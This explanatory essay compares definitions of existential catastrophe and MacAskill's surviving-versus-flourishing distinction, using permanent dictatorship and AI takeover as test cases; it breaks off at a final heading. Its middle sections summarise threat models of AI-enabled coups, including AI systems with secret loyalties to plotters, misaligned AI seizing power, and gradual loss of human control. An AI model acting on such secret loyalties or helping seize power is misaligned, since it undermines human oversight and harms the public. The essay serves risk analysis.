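# How definitions of existential risk blur the line between survival and flourishing

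## What counts as an existential catastrophe, and what surviving and flourishing mean

An existential catastrophe is usually defined as an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of what humanity could still achieve. An existential risk is a risk of such an event. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. It has since become central to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Familiar examples are an asteroid impact, an engineered pandemic and an artificial intelligence (AI) that wipes out humanity. Researchers also apply the term to disasters that leave people alive, such as a world government that nobody can ever escape.

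Since 2025, William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, has argued that people who care about the long-run future have concentrated on *surviving*, and that *flourishing*, the quality of the future if we do survive, deserves about as much effort. But older definitions of existential catastrophe already covered much of what he now lists under flourishing.

Preventing a permanent world dictatorship can count as work on survival or on flourishing, depending on the definition used. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, use an inescapable totalitarian regime as their first example of an existential catastrophe other than extinction, so by their definition preventing one reduces existential risk. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, lists preventing autocracy first among ways to improve the future *given* survival. His concern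 is autocracy after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* likewise places this work among priorities "beyond" reducing the risks of AI takeover and engineered pandemics. A team drafting rules against AI-assisted coups would do the same things under either heading, but a funder who splits a budget between survival and flourishing has to choose a definition to decide which part of the budget should pay for the team.

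### From extinction to lost potential

The narrowest definition covers only extinction. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's wording, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes "the end of existence of our descendants". They like the clarity of this definition, and they recommend the phrase "extinction risk" when a speaker means only extinction.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, starts from the extinction of the human species and revises the definition. The species will end eventually whatever we do, if only with the heat death of the universe, so only *premature* extinction can be the catastrophe. *Homo sapiens* might also evolve or redesign itself into something else without anything having gone wrong, so the definition shouldn't require the biological species to survive. Settlements on other planets that outlive the Earth should count as survival, but an unrelated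 alien civilisation shouldn't make up for our absence. Greaves arrives at the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

She then argues that this leaves out much of what worries people in the field. A nuclear war or a pandemic might reduce humanity to a small population that lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might take permanent control and keep most future people in misery. Extreme climate change might permanently shrink the number of people the Earth can support without hastening extinction. In all these cases people survive but most of the future's value is lost.

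Bostrom's definition covered more than extinction from the start. In 2002 he called a risk existential if it threatened to wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth, or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted the outcomes into four kinds. A *bang* is a sudden disaster that causes extinction. In a *crunch*, human life goes on but can never develop into "posthumanity", a civilisation of beings with capacities far beyond ours. In a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity is reached, but it is only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation changes gradually and irrevocably until the things we value have vanished or survive only to a minuscule degree.

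Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised both the definition and the classes. The new definition covers any threat of premature extinction for Earth-originating intelligent life or of "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He based the new classes on technological maturity, which he defines as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level.

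| Class | What happens | Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Any scenario of premature extinction |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | A collapse without recovery; a stable regime that blocks new technology; endless cycles of collapse and rebuilding |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed" | A rich civilisation of machines that lack consciousness |
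| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then loses them for good | An encounter with hostile extraterrestrials |

Flawed realisation, which Bostrom describes as "irremediably" and "dismally" flawed, matters most for the dispute about flourishing. "Irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly put the situation right later, and "dismally" means that the world realises only a small part of the value it could otherwise have had. He divides these futures into those that never put their technology to good use and those that begin well but are bound to degenerate. His examples of the first kind include vast numbers of minds that are far less happy than they could have been. They also include vast numbers of very happy minds in a world that lacks some other crucial ingredient of value, so a world full of happiness can still count as an existential catastrophe.

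Bostrom ranks such futures with extinction because most of the harm of extinction lies in the loss of the future. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only total extinction also removes the rest of history. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at a time for another billion years, and each lives about a century, the future holds roughly 10^16 lives. An event that forfeits this future while leaving people alive would do comparable harm, so he says the other three classes could involve "similarly enormous losses of expected value".

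This argument measures loss against what was possible, which is a demanding standard. A planet that supports a billion contented people for a billion years, but never reaches technological maturity, would contain all 10^16 of those lives. Under the 2013 classification it would also count as permanent stagnation, and so an existential catastrophe, because Bostrom thinks a mature civilisation that runs minds on computers could support the equivalent of at least 10^52 lives. So his use of "existential" already depended on how good the future turns out, long before anyone proposed flourishing as a separate cause.

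Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. He sees no reason to think that the boundary of our biological species matches what we have reason to value, and adds that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. But this usage makes his label "human extinction" misleading, because the class would exclude a world in which intelligent machines had replaced every person. It is clearer to use two terms. *Human extinction* means that no member of the human lineage survives, including descendant species and uploaded minds (minds copied from brains into computers). *Total extinction* means that no Earth-originating intelligent life survives, including AI. Bostrom's "human extinction" class is therefore total extinction. Greaves's definition of extinction differs again, because survivors must be sentient. If only unconscious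 machines remained, she would class this as extinction, whereas Bostrom would class it as a flawed realisation.

Half the scheme also rests on value judgements. Bostrom points out that he defines extinction and stagnation in purely descriptive terms but flawed realisation and subsequent ruination in normative ones. Two people could agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe, because they disagree about what makes a future good.

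Bostrom uses this concept to propose a rule of thumb, *maxipok*, for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He presents it as an aid to setting priorities and grants that there are other moral ends. He also distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some chance of extinction remains whatever we do, so following maximin would mean acting as if extinction were certain.

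What maxipok requires depends on how existential catastrophe is defined. If only extinction counts, an OK outcome is any future in which someone survives. Under Bostrom's definition, an OK outcome must also avoid stagnation and flawed realisation, so a follower of maxipok already has reason to work on the quality of the future. Maxipok faces objections even under this broader definition, and they are strongest for futures that are good but could have been far better.

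### Potential and expected value

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gave the most compact of the broad definitions, that an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's longterm potential. This covers extinction and everything like it, but it depends heavily on the word "potential", which can naturally mean either the best future still open to us or how good we should expect the future to be, given how likely each outcome is. The two readings differ when a disaster leaves a small chance of recovery, because the best future is then still possible but very unlikely. The standard example is a dictatorship with a faint hope of escape.

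Expected value makes the second reading exact. It is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a future worth 100, a 30% chance of a future worth 10, and a 20% chance of extinction, worth 0. The expected value is 50 + 3 + 0 = 53. Now suppose some event cuts the chance of the best future to 2% and raises the chance of the future worth 10 to 78%. The expected value falls to 2 + 7.8 + 0 = 9.8, a loss of about 82%, even though the chance of extinction is still 20%.

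Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose to define existential catastrophe in just these terms, as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". "Value" stands for whatever we care about, and they have objective probabilities in mind. Greaves develops the idea further. Let E[V] be the expected value of the future as things stand, C the event in question, and X the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

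E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X])

where α is a "large fraction". The left side is what the event costs, and the bracket on the right is what immediate extinction would cost, so the formula tests whether the event is nearly as bad as extinction. Greaves suggests 90% for α and says that 50% would also be reasonable. The event in the example above, with its loss of 82%, is an existential catastrophe at the lower setting and falls short at the higher one. She regards this vagueness as a virtue, because the ordinary concept is vague in the same place.

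The phrase "given C" also covers events that are bad news but do no damage themselves. If astronomers discovered an unstoppable asteroid heading for Earth, we would expect a much worse future, but the discovery wouldn't be the cause. Greaves therefore leans towards a version that adjusts the probabilities only for what the event would cause, not for what it would reveal.

She acknowledges a weakness in the benchmark. Some people doubt that premature extinction would be enormously bad, for instance because they give suffering far more weight than happiness, or because of the harm humans do to other animals. They still have a use for the wider concept, since they may well fear a permanent tyranny, but they would need a different benchmark.

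Expected value can also rise by a large fraction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases it an *existential eucatastrophe*, borrowing Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They note that Bostrom's definition compares us with the most optimistic potential we could reach, so merely failing to achieve a eucatastrophe counts as a catastrophe. They find it more natural to reserve "catastrophe" for things that happen, but their observation shows how hard it is to exclude missed gains from a definition based on potential.

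Greaves thinks the approaches based on potential and on expected value are equivalent in theory once we understand "potential" in the best way. She also considers the complaint that "existential" is an odd word for disasters that people live through. One possible reply, she writes, is that the broad notion does concern the existence of something: "a flourishing future of humanity, perhaps". Two years before MacAskill's series, Greaves was already using flourishing in her survey of the concept to explain what existential catastrophe destroys.

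### Surviving and Flourishing

In his August 2025 series, MacAskill describes two ways to make the future go better, which he calls *Surviving* and *Flourishing*, and argues that work on them is of broadly similar priority. He words the distinction between them differently in different places.

In the main text of the first essay, MacAskill defines Surviving as making sure that humanity avoids near-term catastrophes "like extinction or permanent disempowerment", and Flourishing as improving the future we get if we do avoid them. A footnote defines both as quantities. Surviving is the probability of avoiding "a near-total loss of value this century", which he equates with an existential catastrophe, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future conditional on our survival. His online summary, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025), describes failing to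 Survive as "anything that locks us into a near-0 value future in the near-term". This includes extinction through a biological disaster and permanent disempowerment by a "valueless" superintelligence that leaves humans alive.

All three wordings agree on an ordinary extinction event. They differ on permanent disempowerment, where humans lose control over their future forever, whether or not they die. The main text always counts this as a failure to Survive. In the summary, the outcome depends on what the new rulers are like, so humanity would have Survived if it lost control to AI systems that went on to build something worthwhile.

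The footnote and the summary also differ in a less obvious way, because a loss is a change in value, whereas "near-0" is a level of value. Suppose the expected value of the future is 8% of the best we could feasibly get, and an event fixes it at 0.5%. Over nine-tenths of the expected value is gone, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count as an existential catastrophe and which is arguably a near-total loss. Whether 0.5% is also "near-0" depends on the threshold.

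In a supplement to the series, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell set that threshold. They define a *best feasible future* as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They give that future a value of 100% and total extinction a value of 0. An outcome is near zero if it lies within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Humanity Survives if nothing happens this century that essentially guarantees a near-zero outcome. By this test, the future fixed at 0.5% counts as Surviving, with very poor Flourishing.

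They considered drawing the line between Surviving and Flourishing at exactly zero value, but rejected this because few AI takeovers would leave a future of literally no value, so almost all current longtermist work would have fallen under Flourishing. They admit that their own line also has unintuitive results, since some AI takeovers and some human coups count as failures to Survive while others only lower Flourishing. They thought splitting futures by whether humans are in control was no better, because they found that boundary very blurry.

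MacAskill and Trammell defend the near-zero threshold as a natural way to make "no existential catastrophe" precise, at least as people actually use the phrase. They may be right about usage, but the threshold fits Bostrom's text poorly. A flawed realisation achieves "a small part" of the possible value, and one part in a thousand is a far stricter test. On a plain reading of Bostrom, a future permanently stuck at 5% of the best feasible value is an existential catastrophe, whereas on MacAskill and Trammell's definition humanity has Survived and the missing 95% is a shortfall in Flourishing.

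A permanent dictatorship, an AI takeover after which civilisation carries on, and a pleasant world that stays far below its potential are each close to one of these lines. Which of them count as failures to survive, and which as survival without flourishing? Does the choice of definition change what is worth doing?

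## A permanent world dictatorship

On the narrowest definition, a world regime that nobody can ever overthrow is not an existential catastrophe, because billions of people might live under it for thousands of years. Cotton-Barratt and Ord show what is wrong with that verdict in their Example A, where a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion, with no chance of escape. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up enough ash to stop agriculture for decades and everyone dies.

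If only extinction counts, the existential catastrophe is the eruption, not the earlier takeover. But little was left to lose by the time the volcano erupted, because once the regime was secure, humanity was bound to go extinct eventually and nothing much better was going to happen first. Cotton-Barratt and Ord want to be able to call the takeover the catastrophe. Bostrom's definition allows this, because the takeover permanently and drastically destroyed humanity's potential.

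Example B differs only in that humanity has a slight chance of escaping. Bostrom's definition doesn't make clear whether this takeover is an existential catastrophe, and both answers sound wrong. If it isn't, the concept leaves out an event that we have the same reasons to prevent. If it is, and humanity later escapes and recovers, the loss wasn't permanent.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define existential catastrophe by expected value because they conclude that potential comes in degrees. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 5%. The takeover cuts the expected value from 100 to 5. If the regime later makes escape impossible, the expected value falls from 5 to 0. They count both events as existential catastrophes because each destroys most of the expected value that remained just before it. But the first destroys 95 and the second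 destroys 5, so anyone deciding which one to spend money on preventing would need to know the amounts lost as well as the fractions.

### A one per cent chance of escape

Greaves asks whether we could avoid probabilities by defining existential catastrophe as the loss of most of the value the future would *actually* have had. By that definition, a dictatorship that fell after ten years would never have been an existential catastrophe. But people living under a dictatorship couldn't be certain whether theirs was one, because that would depend on how long the regime lasted.

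This definition also picks out events that look harmless. Suppose you help a stranger across the road. The delay slightly changes who meets whom, and so which children are born, and a century later one of those children founds a permanent tyranny. Your good deed caused the loss of most of the future's value, so by this definition it was an existential catastrophe. Greaves doesn't think this would lead anyone to waste resources, since nobody could have predicted it, but she finds the result arguably a little strange. We can't avoid it by counting only the harm within the event itself, because nearly all the harm of a permanent tyranny comes after it is established. We could require the harm to be reasonably predictable, but then it is simpler to use expected value from the start.

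Most existing definitions refer to "potential" instead, and Greaves tests three readings of that word.

On one reading, humanity's potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves's counterexample is *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*. A totalitarian government takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. The best future is still possible, so on this reading humanity has lost none of its potential. Yet the takeover is plainly the kind of event that the concept of existential catastrophe is meant to cover. Greaves adds that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore even an extinct humanity. Counting only "live" possibilities would again require probabilities, because a live possibility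 is just one that is probable enough. This leads to the second reading, expected value.

On the third reading, which Ord considers in a note to *The Precipice*, humanity's potential is the expected value of the future *if humanity follows the best possible course of action*. We sometimes use the word this way, as when we say that a gifted student who never studies has potential. Greaves objects that we fear many of these scenarios because we don't expect humanity to act for the best in them. If everyone did, the dictator would step down or his army would desert him, and the future would look as good as before, so on this reading even the worst tyranny could leave humanity's potential intact.

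A defender of this reading could say that "humanity" should mean only the people under the regime, since they can't choose for the dictator. That would handle Example A, where nothing the subjects do can succeed, but not a regime that would collapse if everyone rebelled together and survives only because nobody dares to go first. The best course of action would free these people, so on this reading they would still have their potential, even if we were almost sure they would never rebel. Greaves's objection therefore still applies, which leaves expected value as the only one of the three readings that classifies all these regimes sensibly.

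Her formula, which compares the cost of an event with the cost of immediate extinction, can now be applied to the narrow escape hatch. Let the future as things stand have an expected value of 100, and extinction a value of 0. Suppose that a future under a grim regime is worth 2 and that overthrowing the regime would bring the value back to 100. After the takeover, the expected value is

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98

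The takeover loses 97.02 of the 100 in expected value that extinction would lose. That exceeds the threshold α at either 90% or 50%, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe despite the chance of escape. If the regime is milder and a future under it is worth 30, the expected value is 30.7 and the loss is 69.3, which is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%.

The threshold, α, also determines how likely overthrow must be before the grim takeover no longer counts as an existential catastrophe. The chance must exceed about 8% if the threshold is 90%, and about 49% if it is 50%. Two people who agree that a regime is dreadful and has a one-in-four chance of falling could therefore disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe only because they chose different values of α.

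In another of Greaves's cases, *Secret lock-in*, a dictatorship takes over and powerful AI makes it permanent, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else reasonably hopes that the resistance will win. Learning the truth would drastically lower their estimate of the future's value, but, as with the astronomers who spot an asteroid, the news itself would do no damage. Greaves would therefore rather say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover. She grants that this choice has little practical importance. But the case also shows why we shouldn't define catastrophe by changes in people's expectations. If people never learned the truth, they might keep hoping forever, and we would have to say that no catastrophe had occurred.

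### How AI could bring such a regime about

Dictators have always needed the cooperation of people who could refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove much of this dependence, so that a small group or even one person could seize power, including in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Their analysis concerns AI systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.

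MacAskill summarises three main dangers of AI-enabled coups in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). AI systems could be loyal to an individual leader rather than to institutions. They could have secret loyalties that nobody can detect. A small group could have exclusive access to the capabilities that make a coup possible.

Davidson explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), that a coup depends on what people believe about one another. He says a tenth of an army can win if it storms the key buildings, threatens the commanders into silence and announces that the military supports the new government. Soldiers who preferred the old government may do nothing, because each thinks everyone else has accepted the change.

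Military coups are very rare in mature democracies. Davidson is more worried about executive coups, in which a leader already in office removes the checks on their own power, and he gives Hungary and Venezuela as examples of movement in that direction. AI could help such a leader in two ways:

- A leader who controlled the most powerful AI, and denied it to opponents, would have an advantage in the long political struggle that these coups usually involve.
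- AI could replace the officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. In the extreme case, robots replace soldiers altogether, and under current law it might be legal to program them to obey the head of state.

Davidson adds that the plotters wouldn't need to control every machine. If 10% of the systems were secretly loyal to them and the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% could be enough. He also describes a "corporate coup", in which a company that builds the AI for most of a country's weapons uses it to take over. He calls this more speculative because there are few historical precedents, and most involve rich American companies operating in very poor countries.

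Davidson's account of ordinary coups draws on history, but the part about AI is a forecast. In August 2025 he expected AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding or mathematics, because developers can't check political strategies automatically the way they can check code.

A coup in one country would also not by itself create a permanent world regime. MacAskill describes how one could lead to the other, starting with an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Whoever controlled the resulting superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might control nearly all useful labour and could come to function as a world government. Resources in space could make the lead permanent, since the Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. MacAskill also thinks that advanced AI could enforce commitments indefinitely,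 which would let a regime outlast the deaths and changes of heart that have ended earlier ones. Each of these steps is uncertain, and Davidson's coups would lead to Example A only if all of them happened.

Hadshar has since put more weight on slower routes. In a conversation with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she warned that a small elite could gain effective control of the world's political and economic decisions through gradual changes, without any deliberate seizure of power. This is hard to fit into definitions that require a catastrophic *event*. Suppose ten changes each remove 20% of the remaining expected value. No single change comes near Greaves's lower threshold, but together they remove about 89% of the original value. We could treat the whole process as one event, or we could use a version of her definition that Greaves discusses, which compares the expected value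 at two dates and would include the loss however it came about.

A forum post from spring 2026, *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, argues that Claude Mythos, a recent model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly, has already made some routes more plausible. The post's main claim is that the model lets a smaller group of people cause targeted disruption. This bears on how a coup might begin, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could keep power afterwards, let alone permanently.

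### Is preventing dictatorship work on survival?

Bostrom, Ord and Greaves would all count a lasting and oppressive world dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, whereas MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) lists reducing human concentration of power among the promising ways to improve Flourishing. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Trammell, uses efforts to prevent such concentration to illustrate how neglected parts of Flourishing are, because many people worry about autocracy but very few work on AI-enabled military coups.

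MacAskill's main definition, which counts "permanent disempowerment" as a failure to Survive, doesn't settle whether a world dictatorship is such a failure. Nearly all humans would have lost control of their future for good, but one human would have gained it.

The near-zero criterion is more exact, with a margin of 0.1 percentage points. To compare it with Greaves's test, we can use MacAskill's illustrative numbers. An 80% chance of Surviving and a Flourishing of 10% give the future an expected value of 8% of the best feasible. By Greaves's test, a takeover is then an existential catastrophe if it reduces that expected value to below 0.8% when α is 90%, or below 4% when α is 50%. The table applies both tests to five regimes that nobody can overthrow.

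| Value of the future under the regime | Greaves's test, α = 90% | Greaves's test, α = 50% | Near-zero criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe | Humanity Survives |
| 3% | Not a catastrophe | Catastrophe | Humanity Survives |
| 0.4% | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Humanity Survives |
| 0.05% | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Humanity does not Survive |
| −20% | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Humanity Survives |

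The last row is the most surprising, because a regime that filled the galaxy with suffering would be far worse than extinction, yet humanity would have Survived by this criterion, since the future's value would be nowhere near zero. MacAskill accepts this classification, since he says that risks of astronomical suffering affect Flourishing and not Surviving. His model multiplies Surviving by Flourishing and leaves out all futures in which humanity fails to Survive. This is only legitimate if those futures are worth roughly nothing, so a hugely negative future can't be left out. The criterion therefore works within the model, but it is a poor guide to what people ordinarily mean by an existential catastrophe.

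Whether a dictatorship falls below the line depends on the size of its population as well as its cruelty. If we add up the value of every life, a kind dictator who kept a few billion contented people on Earth and forbade anyone to leave might achieve far less than a thousandth of the value that a civilisation spread across many galaxies could. Humanity would then have failed to Survive. Under a harsher dictator who filled those galaxies with people whose lives were only just worth living, humanity might Survive. Someone who thinks that additional happy lives matter less and less as their number grows could conclude that humanity would also Survive under the kind dictator.

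Example B also poses a problem here. MacAskill and Trammell specify how close to zero a future's value must be, but not how likely that future must be to count as "essentially guaranteed". A regime with a 1% chance of being overthrown might or might not meet their definition.

### How bad would a dictator's future be?

People also disagree about where on this scale a real dictatorship would fall. MacAskill has given three reasons to expect a poor future under one. People who win absolute power tend to have bad values, because the struggle for power rewards ruthlessness and even sadism. Public argument, which has helped people improve their moral views, would disappear. And a dictator would have nobody to trade with, so groups with different values could no longer bargain for a future that each of them thought good.

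A commenter under his LessWrong post *How to make the future better* quotes these reasons and doubts all of them. The commenter suggests that seizing power with AI might take less political scheming and more technical foresight, and so might favor a different kind of person. AI-driven persuasion might ruin public debate even if power stayed dispersed, whereas a wise ruler could deliberately create new ways to make moral progress. The commenter also thinks a competitive world could lose opportunities for cooperation that matter more than ordinary trade. These replies show that a dictator's future could be good, but they give little reason to expect it, because they depend on the winner being unusually thoughtful, and nothing in Davidson's account of how coups succeed suggests that such people are more likely to win.

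The disagreement matters because preventing a coup could change the chance of other disasters. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* supposes that a human takeover would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and would prevent one by ending the race to build more powerful AI. A human takeover might then be the best thing that could happen. For example, suppose a free future is worth 100, a human dictatorship 90, and an AI takeover 0. If the chance of an AI takeover is otherwise 20%, the expected value is 80 without a coup and 90 with one.

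A reply in the same discussion disputes the assumption that a coup would make an AI takeover less likely. Plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to control it, so misaligned systems (those with goals their makers didn't intend) might seize power for themselves. If an attempted coup also carried a 20% chance of AI takeover, its expected value would be 72, compared with 80 without it. And if the dictatorship were worth 30 instead of 90, the coup would be worse than no coup even if it removed the risk of AI takeover. None of these calculations depends on whether a dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe.

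Davidson's ranking doesn't depend on it either. He told AXRP that he would put AI-enabled coups perhaps second to AI takeover in importance, but above it as a use of additional effort, because so few people work on them. He also ranks them above terrorism with AI-designed biological weapons. He thinks a bioweapon is unlikely to kill everyone and finds it easier to see how a coup could have permanent effects, though he says he hasn't studied that comparison in depth.

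The definition does matter to someone who follows maxipok and simply minimises existential risk. Forethought discusses plans to slow AI development by giving one country or one international project a large lead. The leader could then take more care, which would make an AI takeover less likely, but concentrating so much power would make autocracy more likely. Suppose such a plan cuts the chance of a worthless AI takeover by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship worth 3% of the best feasible future by 5 points. If the future would otherwise be worth 10%, the plan gains 0.2 percentage points of value from the first change and loses 0.35 from the second, so it does more harm than good. A follower of maxipok would reject the plan under Greaves's test with α at 50%, which counts both outcomes as existential catastrophes, but approve it under the near-zero criterion,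 which counts only the AI takeover.

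## An AI takeover after which civilisation continues

The example about slowing AI development assumed that an AI takeover would leave a worthless future. That may be too simple. AI systems able to defeat humanity could presumably also run power stations, build spacecraft and go on making discoveries, so some kind of civilisation would probably continue. How good it would be and whether any people would live in it are separate questions. Compare three futures:

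- *Empty machines*: AI systems kill every human and build a civilisation that contains no conscious beings.
- *Valuable successors*: AI systems kill every human and build a civilisation of conscious beings whose lives go well.
- *Comfortable disempowerment*: AI systems take control for good and leave humans alive, healthy and well supplied, but with no say in what happens.

Empty machines and valuable successors both involve human extinction. None of the three involves total extinction, because intelligent machines are still there.

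### How the definitions classify the three futures

One of Bostrom's examples of flawed realisation is a future of machines that aren't conscious, which he says would be "in a relevant sense uninhabited". He says that "arguably" nobody in it would matter morally, because this depends on the view that a being must be conscious to matter.

Greaves points out that if AI without sentience replaced humanity and then produced large numbers of beings with good lives, the takeover need not have been an existential catastrophe. Her narrow definition fits this case badly, because sentient life from Earth would have died out early and new sentient life would have appeared afterwards.

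Greaves also accepts that our replacement by valuable successors need not be a catastrophe, at least from an impartial point of view, which gives our own species no special weight. She requires that the successors have intelligence and sentience, the two properties that make humans unusually important.

Under a definition based on expected value, such as Greaves's, an AI takeover that killed everyone could even be an existential eucatastrophe. MacAskill's illustrative figures put the expected value of the future at 8% of the best feasible. If the takeover guaranteed a future worth 16%, even after subtracting the harm of killing eight billion people, expected value would double, which is enough to meet Greaves's definition. The definition measures only how good we should expect the future to be, not what anyone may do to bring it about, so someone can accept this absurd-sounding conclusion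 and still think the killing would be the worst crime in history.

The table shows whether each definition counts each future as a catastrophe, or, in the last two rows, as a failure to Survive.

| Definition | Empty machines | Valuable successors | Comfortable disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total extinction | No | No | No |
| Greaves's narrow definition (extinction of intelligent, sentient life) | Yes | No | No |
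| Bostrom's definition | Yes | Only if they achieve a small part of what was possible | Only if the future achieves a small part of what was possible |
| Loss of most expected value | Yes | Depends on how good their future is | Depends on what the AI systems do |
| MacAskill's main text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MacAskill and Trammell's near-zero criterion | Yes | Only if their future is worth almost nothing | Only if the future is worth almost nothing |

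The definitions based on value do not settle how to classify comfortable disempowerment, because the humans may account for very little of the value at stake. If we simply add up the value of lives, Bostrom's figures of 10^16 lives on Earth and at least 10^52 for a mature civilisation imply that contented humans on Earth contribute at most about one part in 10^36 of what was possible. The value of the future then depends almost entirely on what the AI systems do with everything else. If they fill space with unconscious machinery, the future contains almost none of the possible value, whether they kept humans as comfortable dependants or killed them all. A definition based on this sum therefore classifies the two outcomes alike, even though no difference could matter more to the people alive at the time.

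### Would AI successors have value?

Whether a real takeover would look more like empty machines or valuable successors depends first on whether the AI systems would be conscious. Several people debated this in writing in March 2025 in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, which Tremlett (2025) hosted on the EA Forum. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

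MacAskill thought it at least 80% likely that there would be many conscious AIs if AI took over. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, expected a single system to take over and thought it would be neither conscious nor interested in anything humans value. His reason was that AI shares no evolutionary history or biology with us.

A user called finm, apparently Forethought's Fin Moorhouse, replied that octopuses seem to be conscious, though their last common ancestor with vertebrates was a simple worm. If the worm wasn't conscious, consciousness evolved at least twice. If it was, wiring together about a thousand nerve cells may be enough to produce consciousness. Colbourn conceded that consciousness might have arisen more than once and might come in degrees. But octopuses still have nerve cells shaped by natural selection, so while the example shows that consciousness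 doesn't need a recent shared ancestor, it doesn't show that a computer can be conscious.

David Manheim, another participant, doubted MacAskill's figure for a different reason. He expected unconscious systems to be the ones built, because they are likely to be simpler and more useful. He said he would think differently if great intelligence required consciousness, but he didn't find that obvious. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence on that point, so MacAskill's 80% and Colbourn's confidence in the opposite answer are both personal judgements.

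Consciousness wouldn't be enough to make such a civilisation good, because conscious machines could have terrible lives, and a civilisation of miserable machines would be worse than one with no conscious beings. Another guest, the AI researcher and grantmaker Tyler John, expected our descendants to use much of their energy on copies of human brains or on "digital slaves". He was describing a future that humans shape, but AI rulers could have the same reasons to create useful minds without caring how they feel.

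### Losing control without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues argue that humans could also end up disempowered without any AI system seizing power. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people to run them. If AI can do nearly everything more cheaply, that need disappears, and we may lose much of our influence.

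People earn wages because firms need their work, and they spend those wages on things they want, so production largely follows human wishes. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI gains an advantage over one that doesn't. As more firms do this, workers receive a smaller share of income and their spending directs less of what the economy makes. Managers who insist on approving every decision slow their companies down, so they also have a reason to hand decisions over to AI.

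Culture has depended on people to create ideas and pass them on. Beliefs that ruined everyone who held them tended to die out with those people, which put some limit on how harmful a culture could become. AI systems can write, compose, argue and keep people company, and in time they may produce and consume much of culture. Ideas could then spread because they suit AI systems or hold people's attention, even if they make human lives worse.

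States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and often listen to them less. Kulveit and colleagues fear a similar effect wherever most tax revenue comes from AI. A state with automated police and administrators would also have less to fear from strikes or mass protest. Elections might continue, but voters would have less power to enforce the result.

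People usually protect themselves from a failure in one of these systems by using another. They vote for laws that restrain companies, or campaign to change what the government does. This becomes harder if human influence declines in all three at once, especially since wealthy AI-run firms could pay for lobbying and persuasive media. Humans could lose influence even if every AI system does what its owner asks, because competition could push every owner to give up more control. Hadshar's slow route to concentrated power ends with a small elite in charge, but here the elite could lose control along with everyone else.

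Kulveit and colleagues call the result existential because they expect it to be effectively irreversible. Once people have lost their economic value, political leverage and much of their influence over culture, they have few ways to regain any of it. The process might not leave people comfortable either, because systems that humans no longer control might compete with them for land, energy and other things they need to live.

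This argument relies on incentives and on historical comparisons such as the oil states, and nobody has measured the whole process. Its most doubtful assumption is that people will fail to coordinate. Humans would start out legally owning AI systems and controlling the governments that regulate them, and they could ask AI advisers to warn them of what was happening. But a country that restricted AI might fall behind one that didn't, so seeing the danger wouldn't be enough to stop it.

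### For and against counting comfortable disempowerment

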